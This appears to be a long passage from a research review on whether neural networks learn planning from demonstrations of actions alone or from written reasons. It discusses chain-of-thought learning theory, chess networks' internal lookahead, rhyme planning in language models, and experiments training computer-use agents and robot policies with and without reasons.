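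Wies and colleagues proved that, with intermediate labels, a simple recurrent network can learn parity in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the length of the input, roughly as a fixed power of it. Without the labels, the number grows exponentially. In an experiment, a transformer the size of BERT (a language model from 2018) learned the 32-bit task easily with the labels, but learned nothing without them in more than two million updates. As Wies and colleagues acknowledge, their negative proof covers only gradient descent on the full data. Other researchers have shown that descent on small random samples can learn parity from a specially designed starting point.

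Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) studied a more general case in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. A fixed rule f adds one token to the text at each of T steps, and the last token is the answer. One learner receives only questions and answers, and another also receives the tokens in between.

| | Answers only | Every step |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, in the worst case | Grow in proportion to T | Grow at most with log T |
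| Effect of raising T from 10 to 1,000 | 100 times as many | 3 times as many |
| Computation needed when f is a simple threshold rule | No efficient method exists, under a standard assumption | An efficient method exists |

The two learners do not always need different numbers of examples. If f comes from a finite list of rules, a number of examples that depends on the length of the list, and not on T, is enough for either learner. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes later work that removes the explicit dependence on T for learners who see every step, but introduces a larger factor elsewhere.

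Joshi and colleagues consider the difference in computation more important. A threshold rule outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the preceding bits is large enough. When the learner has every step, each step gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard software can solve thousands of them together. When the learner has only the answer, the inequalities involve intermediate bits that it does not know. Joshi and colleagues proved that no learning method can solve this version efficiently in general if a widely believed assumption holds. The assumption would follow from the security of RSA encryption, for example.

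A model trained with written steps does not have to keep writing them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that, for parity, a transformer can learn to do the steps internally as training removes the written ones in stages. The same procedure took the small star-graph transformer from three steps to six.

These theorems support the structured view in the hardest cases, assuming that the steps are correct and small enough to learn one at a time. An expert's written thoughts may skip or misdescribe the difficult part of the reasoning, and the proofs don't cover thoughts like that.

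### Whether natural data form a curriculum

Supporters of the scale-only view can fairly reply to the single-depth experiments that nobody trains a general model only on six-step problems. Recordings of office work contain tasks ranging from one step to long projects, and a model could learn the short ones first and build on them. Natural data would then form a curriculum, a sequence of problems from easy to hard, without anyone designing it.

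The experiments with mixed puzzles support much of this reply, and the most recent one shows how far it holds. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained language models to name the next step of a proof without writing any reasoning first. The proofs used invented words, in the style of "if Alice is a zorbi, then Alice is a …". The curriculum started with a maximum lookahead of 8 and raised it by 8 each time the model reached 98% accuracy. The comparison model was trained with the same amount of computation, but on the full range of easy and hard problems, in equal proportions, from the beginning.

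A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256 when trained with the curriculum. With the unordered mixture, it also reached 98% on lookaheads of up to 128, using 1.25 to 2.3 times as much computation, but stalled at about 45% when the lookaheads went up to 256. A depth of 128 is far beyond anything in the single-depth experiments, so including easy cases in the data helps a great deal, and their order matters mainly for the deepest problems.

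Unlike natural data, those mixtures contained every depth equally often. Huang and colleagues used artificial problems partly because examples with a very large lookahead are rare in real reasoning data. Suppose each extra step of lookahead makes a decision half as common. Then about one decision in a million would need 20 steps. A corpus of a billion decisions would contain roughly a thousand of them, but only one or so that needed 30 steps. Getting the same number of examples with one more step of lookahead would require doubling the corpus. The models trained on random graphs failed because of the same kind of scarcity.

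The reply also depends on long plans being built from the same steps as short ones. This is true in a star graph, where a deeper puzzle repeats the same lookup more times. Some office tasks are similar, such as tracing a payment back through a chain of invoices. But practice at short tasks like finding the right menu teaches little about how to organise a ledger in March so that the December audit goes smoothly.

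Larger models had a higher limit in the curriculum experiments. Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the progress of three models from the Pythia family, which share the same training data. The curves level off at lookaheads of about 51, 82 and 235 for models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. These ceilings are extrapolations, and the largest model had reached only 133. But progress had already slowed in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, which used about 42% of its computation to get from a lookahead of 70 to 75.

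Pretraining mattered even more than size. Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 35 within a fixed budget when trained from random parameters, while the pretrained version reached it with about 117 times less computation. The pretrained version also had a higher fitted ceiling, at 324 compared with 120. This advantage may come partly from the written reasons in the pretraining text. FDM-1 would have to get the same advantage from screen recordings and transcripts.

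## Planning found inside networks trained on moves and text

Chess provides the best evidence for the scale-only view. Its games contain positions that need anywhere from one to ten moves of calculation, so the data form a natural curriculum, and an engine can check every answer. Some networks now play strongly without search, and researchers have looked inside them to see whether they plan.

### Copying a chess engine

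In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind asked how much of a chess engine's search a network could learn. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. Stockfish searches possible continuations and estimates the chance of winning. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, has about 530 million positions and 15.3 billion scored moves. A single Stockfish process would have taken about 24 years to label it.

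The team trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these scores. The network plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz (fast) games on Lichess, which is in the grandmaster range. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only about 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

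Against other programs on Lichess, the same network reached a rating of only 2299. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them against people in slow games.

The network also had some help in winning positions. When several moves all win, their scores are nearly equal, and the network carries no plan over from one move to the next. In one game, a smaller version began a mate in five when a mate in three was available, with no guarantee that it would follow through. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them had a winning chance above 99%. Otherwise the network played without search.

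### Best moves and scores

This network did not learn from actions alone, because the human games supplied only the positions and Stockfish supplied a value for every move. But Ruoss and colleagues also trained three networks of 9 million parameters on a million games. One predicted the value of each action, one predicted the value of each state, and one learned Stockfish's best move by behavioural cloning.

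They compared the networks by Elo rating, in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. The ratings below are relative to the cloned network in each comparison.

| Training target | Labels from a million games | Puzzles solved | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 55 million | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
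| Best move | 55 million | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network had about 30 times as many labels as the others, because a position has one best move but about 30 legal moves to score. When Ruoss and colleagues gave each network 40 million labels, the action-value network's lead over the cloned network fell by about half, and its lead over the state-value network disappeared. The cloned network was still about 250 points behind both, which means an expected score of about 19% against either.

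Ruoss and colleagues suspect that this gap remains because the best move alone doesn't show how good the other moves are. Suppose Stockfish gives three moves winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%. The label for cloning records only that the first is best, so it treats the second the same as the third. The researchers expect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

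Some of the gap may also come from how the networks choose a move. The cloned network runs only once per turn, while the two value networks run once for every legal move. The state-value network also uses the rules of chess to produce the position after each move, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

The cloned network is the relevant one for the scale-only view because it learned from best moves alone. Even with so small a network, this was enough to learn a good deal of tactics. The team compared the networks only at 9 million parameters, so the result does not show whether the gap would shrink with scale. The expert was also an engine, which chooses its moves by calculation and is more consistent than people are.

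Chess-specific design can replace some of the scale. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave their network a richer way to represent how two squares relate, since a bishop may matter more to a distant square on its diagonal than to the square next to it. In small networks, this raised move-prediction accuracy by 1.8 percentage points over the simplest method, while doubling a network's size adds about 1.5. Their largest network, which has 243 million parameters and picks a move in one pass, slightly outplayed the largest ChessBench network with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. But it was also trained on far more games, about 500 million, which an earlier network had played against itself using search.

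Evidence on transfer is less favourable. Fischer random chess uses the usual pieces and moves but shuffles the back row at the start, so memorised openings help little while tactical reasons still apply. The smallest of the main ChessBench networks was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random. Ratings in the two games may not be exactly comparable, and larger networks might lose less. Still, a player who had learned the reasons behind good opening moves should not drop by 500 points.

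### Lookahead inside Leela Chess Zero

A network could play chess well by looking ahead or by recognising a great many patterns. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, without the search that the program normally uses alongside it. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

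This network's training was close to behavioural cloning of an expert that searches. It learned mainly to predict how often an earlier program's search had visited each legal move in a position, and it also learned to predict who won. The training targets left out the lines that the search had examined, so the network had to develop any lookahead itself. But the visit counts gave it more information than the move played, because they also showed how much the search had explored the alternatives.

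Jenner and colleagues used Lichess puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move, although nothing happens on h4 until the third move.

They tested this with activation patching, which measures whether a network uses the information stored in a particular place:

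1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, for example with one piece removed, in which a different move is best.
3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

The alterations had to change the network's choice while hardly affecting a weaker network, so that the test would detect calculation more than simple patterns. Replacing the layer 10 activations for the third move's destination square had an average effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

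Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Blocking that connection cut the odds of the correct move by a factor of at least 4.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together.

Jenner and colleagues' remaining evidence came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in an easily extracted form. Their probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy. A probe can sometimes succeed by learning the task itself, so they also trained one on a network with random parameters, and that probe's accuracy was only 15%. Since patching shows that the network also uses the information, the two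 methods together make a good case that it looks ahead.

The evidence comes from selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. Most of these begin with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in those that do not. The experiments followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

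Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to later moves and to puzzles with two good lines. He found information about the fifth move and, much more faintly, the seventh, which seems to be near the network's limit. The strength of the effect depended heavily on the pattern of squares involved. In the puzzles with two good lines, corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. This is consistent with the network considering more than one continuation, though it falls short of the systematic comparison that a search program makes.

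This result is important for the scale-only view because it shows that training on the outcomes of a search can produce lookahead inside a network without any record of the search itself. The lookahead also goes beyond the three steps that a small transformer learned from star graphs of a single depth. But the expert here was a program that searched before every move, and its visit counts gave the network information that ordinary recordings of people lack.

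### When the network finds the move but does not play it

A network that looks ahead may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network by passing each layer's activations directly to the output stage, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer's activations produced the winning move, but the final layer's produced a different one. Nearly half of the winning lines in these puzzles ended in checkmate.

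The network seemed to be looking ahead in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests, they found the same pattern of effects, somewhat weaker, and a probe could still predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But in the last layers, the network's preference shifted towards safe moves. The winning lines usually involved a sacrifice, and the network mostly replaced their first move with a quiet one.

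To test this explanation, they adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129. So the weight given to threats caused many of the failures, though it also helped in some positions.

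The network's latent planning failed to transfer to these puzzles as one would hope, probably because such positions are rare in ordinary games. A safe move is usually right in those games, and the network kept favoring safe moves in positions where they fail. It is less likely that the training data taught too much caution. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original search on the failed puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move, so a network that predicted its training target perfectly would have solved nearly all of them.

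In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a single decision in more detail, using a newer Leela network. Each number in a network's activations usually mixes several concepts, so the team trained substitute layers that represent the same computation with a few active "features". Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square".

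In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Some of its computation was correct, since it had carried the information that White's bishop controls h7 to that square and had registered that Black's rook does not defend it. When they copied the feature for a rook's defence onto h7, the probability of the queen's capture fell to 9.3%, as it should if the rook could recapture.

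But when Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn on g2, the probability of checkmate jumped to 91.7%. That pawn plays no part in the mate, which ends the game immediately. They traced its influence to features for defence. The network had the information needed to find the mate, but these defensive features outweighed it even though defence no longer mattered.

The study also compared the network's top two moves across many positions. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only about 7%, which suggests that the network evaluates rival moves largely in parallel, rather than one after another as a search program does. The study covers one network, and some of the network's features remain hard to interpret.

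### How far the lookahead reaches

Miłosz and colleagues measured how performance changes with depth in this newer network. A puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds a winning move at every turn. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of its chance of finding the first move, assuming that the rest of the puzzle is then as hard as a typical puzzle one move shorter. Puzzle length counts only moves by the side giving mate, so mate in five requires looking nine turns ahead.

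| Moves to checkmate | Puzzles solved | Estimated chance of finding the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

Longer puzzles give the network more chances to make a mistake, but the first move also seems to become harder to find, judging by the last column. Accuracy falls most sharply at about the depth where Cruz found only faint traces of future moves, though he studied an older network. The network doesn't suddenly fail at any depth, and it still solves more than half of the mates in five without search.

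Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one. First, visit counts only roughly indicate which move gives a player without search the best chance of winning. Second, the training games came from a stronger player that searched, which creates a distributional shift.

They tried to correct both by letting the network play against itself without search and rewarding it for better results. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, and accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to about 81%. The network mostly learned to promote winning moves that it had already ranked second or third. It did not recover winning moves to which it had given less than about a 5% chance. Another copy, trained on puzzles alone, solved 96.8% of a general set, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points, so skill at puzzles is an unreliable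 measure of playing strength.

### Choosing a word in advance

The same question about planning applies to written text. A published couplet is action-only data about the poet, since it shows the words in order but not whether the poet chose the rhyme first and wrote the line to fit. A language model that writes one token at a time could work towards a rhyme from the start of a line or look for one only at the end.

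In 2025, Anthropic researchers found evidence of planning in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that the researchers found features for the rhyming word, "rabbit", that were active before the model wrote it. When they altered these features, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

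Hanna and Ameisen turned this into a definition with two conditions. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that come before the planned word, so that they lead up to it. A model is planning only if it does both. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next anyway, so the representation has not shaped the words leading up to the answer.

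Their simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because the word after that is "accountant". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", which is far more common. Performance improved with size, and the largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

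The smaller models often got the later word right but failed to make the earlier words fit it. In a similar test about dogs leaving a group, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate that one dog remained, but wrote "there are 1 dog".

To find what caused the choice of "an", Hanna and Ameisen broke the activations into features and looked for those representing the planned word. Switching off features such as "accountant" made "an" less likely in sentences the models had got right. Strengthening them fivefold made "an" much more likely in sentences the models had got wrong. The same changes had almost no effect when the answer was "a", probably because a model can produce the more common article without planning. These results are causal evidence of planning, but only one word ahead.

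Couplets require much more. The largest model whose internals the team examined produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound of the first line's last word and produced a word to match.

Hanna and Ameisen then changed the stored rhyme sound at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they met the first condition. To test the second, the team removed the final word from both the original lines and the lines written after the change, then asked the models to finish each line with the new rhyme. The models succeeded about equally often with both sets, so the earlier words in the lines written after the change had not prepared for the new rhyme.

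The larger models showed signs of planning over short phrases. Some of their features prepared for a particular word a few words ahead, such as "night" in "in the night". When the team activated these features during ordinary prose, the larger models more often wrote a whole phrase around the word. But the features occurred in only a small minority of couplets. Planning improved with scale throughout the Qwen-3 family, but it still didn't extend far ahead.

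### Information that a model stores but does not use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probing and patching to study couplets in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, typically about eight tokens before the rhyme. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the first token of the second line. In ordinary prose, probes predicting a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing common words. Taken alone, the probing results suggest that large models generally plan their rhymes at the line break.

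Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While a model was continuing the line ending in "fright", they replaced its activations at the line break with those from the line ending in "fear". If the model relied on a rhyme stored there, its next line should rhyme with "fear".

When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, 67% of the continuations from Gemma-3-27B used the new rhyme. In the other 13 models, at most 7% did. Those models had information about the rhyme at the line break but made little or no use of it. Nearly all of them changed their rhyme far more often when the activations were replaced at the last word of the first line, so they were apparently using that word to choose the rhyme when they reached the end of the second line. The Qwen-3 models in Hanna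 and Ameisen's study behaved the same way.

Ma and Rui suggest a simple reason why a probe can succeed even when the model has no plan. At the line break, a model may attend to the previous word for some other purpose and also pick up information about its sound. A probe can then detect this information, although nothing later in the computation depends on it. The same problem could affect any claim that a model has learned a demonstrator's reasons if the evidence is that a probe can find them in its activations.

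In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break at about the 30th of 62 layers, mostly through five attention heads. Even this is weaker evidence of planning than the Anthropic team reported. Ma and Rui counted any word with the right rhyme, so their result shows that the model keeps track of the rhyme sound, but not whether it has chosen a word or writes the line to prepare for one. They also used only five pairs of first lines.

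Size cannot fully explain the difference between the models, because two of those that ignored the line break, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, are larger than Gemma-3-27B. Both studies used open models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their results do not set an upper limit on what language models can plan.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing, which let models avoid planning in the star graphs, also puts little pressure on language models to plan backwards. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", its loss increases only on that token, whereas having to continue from its own "a" would also make the text that followed worse. They expect that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would put more pressure on it to plan.

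## Training on the same actions with and without written reasons

The most direct way to measure what written reasons add is to train two models on the same actions and give only one the reasons. Researchers have tried versions of this since at least 2022. Procedure Cloning (2022) trained policies to reproduce the intermediate steps of an expert program's computation, such as its search through a maze. Thought Cloning (2023) paired actions in a small grid world with written thoughts. Searchformer (2024) trained transformers on logs of A*, a classical search algorithm, and they did better than transformers trained only on the finished plans. In all three, a program could supply the reasoning. Recordings of people at work don't come from such a program, so somebody usually has to write the reasons afterwards.

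### Reasons added to recordings of computer use

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, on actions alone, using about 27,000 demonstrations with roughly half a million actions. The model completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the original version of OSWorld-Verified, and adding more demonstrations helped little. *VideoAgentTrek* reports a score of 4.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a similar model that had no such training. Training on actions alone therefore seems to have had almost no effect on performance on this benchmark.

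Success with Wang and colleagues' full recipe, which includes written thoughts, rose from 9.8% with 7,000 demonstrations to 18.5% with 27,000. But the recipe also includes several recent screenshots, general text, and practice at locating buttons and other items on the screen, so the written reasons don't account for all of the difference between 4.4% and 18.5%.

Even the process of writing the reasons changed more than the reasons. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for three jobs:

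- It compared the screen before and after each action and flagged mistaken or redundant steps, which training then skipped.
- It wrote a thought for each remaining step. It could see the action itself, with a red marker on the spot where the person had clicked.
- It rewrote vague task descriptions and scored the demonstrations for quality.

Each step in the finished data has three layers of text: a description of the screen, a thought covering earlier steps and the plan for the next ones, and a short statement of the action. Wang and colleagues varied these layers in several experiments.

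| What varied | Version | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts in the training data | Short | 11.5% |
| | Long, with reflection on errors | 15.3% |
| Layers in the training data | Thought and action only | 13.1% |
| | Mixture of all three layers | 18.5% |
| What the trained model writes before acting | Action statement only | 16.9% |
| | Thought and action | 18.5% |
| | Screen description, thought and action | 17.6% |

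None of these experiments removes only the reasons. The comparison of short and long thoughts comes closest. In it, more detailed reasons raised the success rate by 3.8 percentage points, or about 14 of the 369 tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the longer thoughts helped the model notice and correct its own mistakes.

The last three rows describe a single trained model. It scored only 1.6 points lower when it skipped the thought than when it wrote one, and that difference may be noise. When the team ran the model repeatedly with slightly randomised outputs, it averaged 16.9% even when it wrote thoughts. Most of the benefit of the thoughts therefore seems to come from training on them.

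*VideoAgentTrek* may have had a better source of reasons, because its steps come from online tutorials, in which people often explain what they are doing. GPT-5 wrote a reason for each step from the action, the screens before and after it, and a transcript of the narration from a minute before the action to a minute after. Some of the reasons may therefore be close to the demonstrator's own. But the paper doesn't report results for a model trained without the reasons, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

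### Accurate reasons for long tasks

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided using a stronger model or pretraining text by starting from random parameters and training only on their own artificial data. They built a crafting game in which a player combines basic materials into a target item and has to ignore some useless ones. The game never displays the recipes, so a model must learn them from demonstrations.

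One model learned to output each action directly. Another first wrote out its reasoning, which covered the ingredients the target needed, how to make any that were missing, and which inventory items to use. In one recipe, crystalgrain and glowfern make a quartz solution. The reasoning works back from the target to the available materials, much as a star graph solver traces back from the target node.

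Writing out the reasoning raised the average success rate from 89.5% to 98.9% on tasks of one to five steps. It added 39.3 points on tasks of six to eight steps and 45.8 points on longer tasks. The model that didn't write out its reasoning learned faster at first and needed fewer tokens, but it levelled off at a lower success rate. Stopping the experiment early or testing only short tasks could easily have made the reasoning seem hardly worth the extra tokens.

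This is strong evidence that written reasons help, but in a favourable case. The reasons were correct, complete and broken into small steps. They also stated which subgoal each action served, which the direct model had to infer. A person's notes on a day's work would rarely be as good.

Training on short plans with written reasoning did not teach models to produce long ones. Men and colleagues trained further models on different mixtures of task lengths, apparently with the same kind of reasoning. The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

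| Demonstrations in training | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the short ones | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus 5% of the middle ones | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| All the short and middle ones, plus 50% of the long ones | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

A model that knew the recipes and could carry out five steps almost always failed at tasks of six to eight. Adding a few longer examples made a large difference, which is encouraging for learning from natural recordings, where long tasks are rare. But the improvement at each length depended on having examples of about that length. With only 5% of the long demonstrations, the success rate on long tasks was 11.5%.

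Flawed demonstrations hurt performance on long tasks much more than on short ones. When eight of the twelve formats in the training data contained poor decisions, success on middle and long tasks fell almost to zero. Errors compound over a long task. For example, a policy that makes the right decision 90% of the time at each step completes three steps without a mistake 73% of the time, but 15 steps only 21% of the time. The flawed demonstrations also left out the reasoning, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of poor decisions from that of missing reasons. It suggests that Claude's removal of mistaken steps could account for some of Wang and colleagues' gains.

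### Plans written before the action

A model that plays a game can write down its reasons as it plays, so nobody has to reconstruct them. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, and write a plan every few steps. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 of these games. One copy was trained on both the plans and the actions, and the other on the same actions with the plans deleted.

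The copy with plans got further in the game throughout training. Its predictions also stayed closer to those of the original model, so it may have retained more of its earlier training. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that plans make the later actions easier to predict. For example, if the plan is to collect wood for a table, the next ten moves towards the trees follow from it. A model trained without the plan has to infer the purpose from the moves.

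These plans are better evidence about the effect of real reasons than Claude's thoughts are, because the player wrote them before it acted and could then follow them. The comparison is still imperfect, because the copies received different prompts and only one of them could write plans while it played.

Without extra training, the 70-billion-parameter model did best when it planned at moderate intervals, and worse when it planned at every step or never. In a separate graph-exploration task, the version that planned at every step also backtracked most often. Replanning at every step gives an agent many chances to abandon a good plan halfway through.

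The plans also gave people a way to direct the agent. After reinforcement learning, the smaller model could complete the game by collecting diamonds when it followed human-written plans, which it never managed on its own. Fine-tuning on plans was not enough to teach it to follow them this well. The result supports the argument that readable reasons help people control a system, provided the system also learns to act on them.

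### Whether the model has to write its reasons when it acts

A model that writes before it acts gets more computation for each decision, so it might do better even if training on the reasons taught it nothing about choosing actions. Robots are useful for testing this because many of their policies have two parts. A backbone reads the camera images and the instruction and can write text, and an action module turns the backbone's activations into movements. Researchers can train the backbone to write reasons and stop the action module from reading them.

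In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of such a policy on the same demonstrations. The first learned only the actions. In the other two, the backbone also learned to write reasons, p(z | x), where x is what the robot has observed and z is the reason. The second version's action module could read these reasons, so it learned p(y | x, z), where y is the action. The third version's action module could not read them, so it learned p(y | x).

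When the robot acts, the backbone generates z from x alone. Lu and colleagues point out that reading z therefore gives the action module extra computation but no new information.

| Test | Actions only | Reads the reasons | Trained on the reasons but never reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, four counting tasks | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% |
| RMBench, four memory tasks | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
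| LIBERO-Plus, handling objects in altered conditions | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Driving in simulation, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |

The policy that never read its current reasons performed about as well as the one that read them. It was also faster, because it did not have to wait for the text. On LIBERO-Plus it produced an action in 147 milliseconds, compared with 495 for the other policy.

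The first two rows overstate the value of reasons. In those tests the text also served as a memory, because each policy with reasons kept a running list of the subtasks it had attempted and the action-only policy did not. Nearly all of the gain on RMBench came from one task, pressing a button a given number of times, where success rose from 7.7% to about 74% and a simple counter might have helped as much.

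LIBERO-Plus and the driving test are fairer comparisons, because there the text was not used as a memory. Training on reasons added 5.3 points on LIBERO-Plus and 6.1 on the driving test, even when the action module never read the reasons. On the standard LIBERO tasks, where conditions resemble the training data, all three policies succeeded about 98% of the time. The gain appeared when the conditions changed and was largest when the robot started from a different position, which is evidence that the reasons improved transfer.

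Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A quarter of the training examples taught their model to act directly, half taught it to write thoughts before acting, and the rest taught it to follow supplied thoughts. A short marker in the input indicated which to do. On nine simulated tasks, the model outperformed ordinary cloning with every amount of data they tried, from 300 to 3,000 demonstrations. It did about equally well with and without writing its thoughts on the harder tasks where they compared the two.

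With a real robot arm, the hybrid model succeeded in 63% of attempts, compared with 41% for a model trained on the same actions alone. On tasks with unfamiliar objects or placements, the figures were 54% and 29%. There were few attempts, and results varied widely by task. For example, the hybrid model was worse at putting a rubber duck in a bowl but succeeded every time at putting a mushroom in a bag.

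These results suggest that, for many robot tasks, reasons help mainly by changing what the network learns, but they do not show that writing reasons while acting is unnecessary in general. Moving an object to a bowl takes little calculation, and the necessary steps may fit into one pass through the network. The small transformer that solved 20-step star graphs when it wrote the backward trace could learn only six steps without writing it. Mazzaglia and colleagues also expect tasks that need memory or advanced reasoning to benefit from thoughts written while acting. Men and colleagues did not test whether their model could still make long plans after it stopped writing.

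### Whether the content of the reasons matters

Any extra text gives a network more to learn from, whether or not it contains reasons. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* with a simulated robot that adjusts a bottle. They collected 500 human demonstrations, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the physical reasons for the movements. Their own method trains the robot policy's activations to resemble a numerical representation of these reasons. The policy never reads or writes the reasons themselves.

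| Use of text during training | Success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Reasons supplied as input | 71% |
| Reasons predicted as text | 74% |
| Activations matched to one summary of the reasons | 85% |
| Activations matched to the reason for each phase of the movement | 90% |
| Activations matched to the task instruction | 58% |

The gap between the reasons (85%) and the task instruction (58%) shows that the content of the text made a difference. But the instruction is an unusually poor target because it probably varies little from one movement to another. Matching it may have made the network represent different movements in the same way, which would explain why the instruction did worse than no text.

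The comparison between 79% and 90% is more informative. With 100 attempts, an 11-point difference is only modest evidence, but the phase-by-phase reasons also gave the best results on two tasks they did not describe. The success rate rose from 45% to 54% for shaking a bottle and from 20% to 26% for moving a can. The single summary did not help on either task. Reasons seem most useful when each is tied to the action it explains.

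Predicting the reasons as text did not help in this experiment, although it helped in Lu and colleagues' tests. The results differ for robots with different designs and data, and no single explanation clearly accounts for the differences. *EgoLAP*, which also hides the reasons from the action module, reports a gain of 35.6 points from its explanations of contact and geometry, which worked much better than a combination of subtask plans, object locations and traced paths. It also cites a large study that found no benefit when actions depended on written chains of thought.

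A model can also learn to write convincing reasons without learning to reason. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a language model with 2 billion parameters to look ahead. Before each action, the model wrote what it predicted would happen next and how confident it was that the plan would succeed. The comparison model already wrote ordinary thoughts, so the experiment tests the effect of adding foresight, not of adding reasons in general.

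The result depended on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. One version had trained on 200 billion tokens of ordinary agent trajectories. Another had trained on these trajectories after a language model inserted summaries of what happened later, with an estimate of the chance of success.

| Earlier training | Test | Ordinary thoughts | Lookahead text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trajectories | Search questions | 38.2 | 37.4 |
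| | Competition mathematics | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Trajectories with summaries of the future | Search questions | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| | Competition mathematics | 10.1 | 11.4 |

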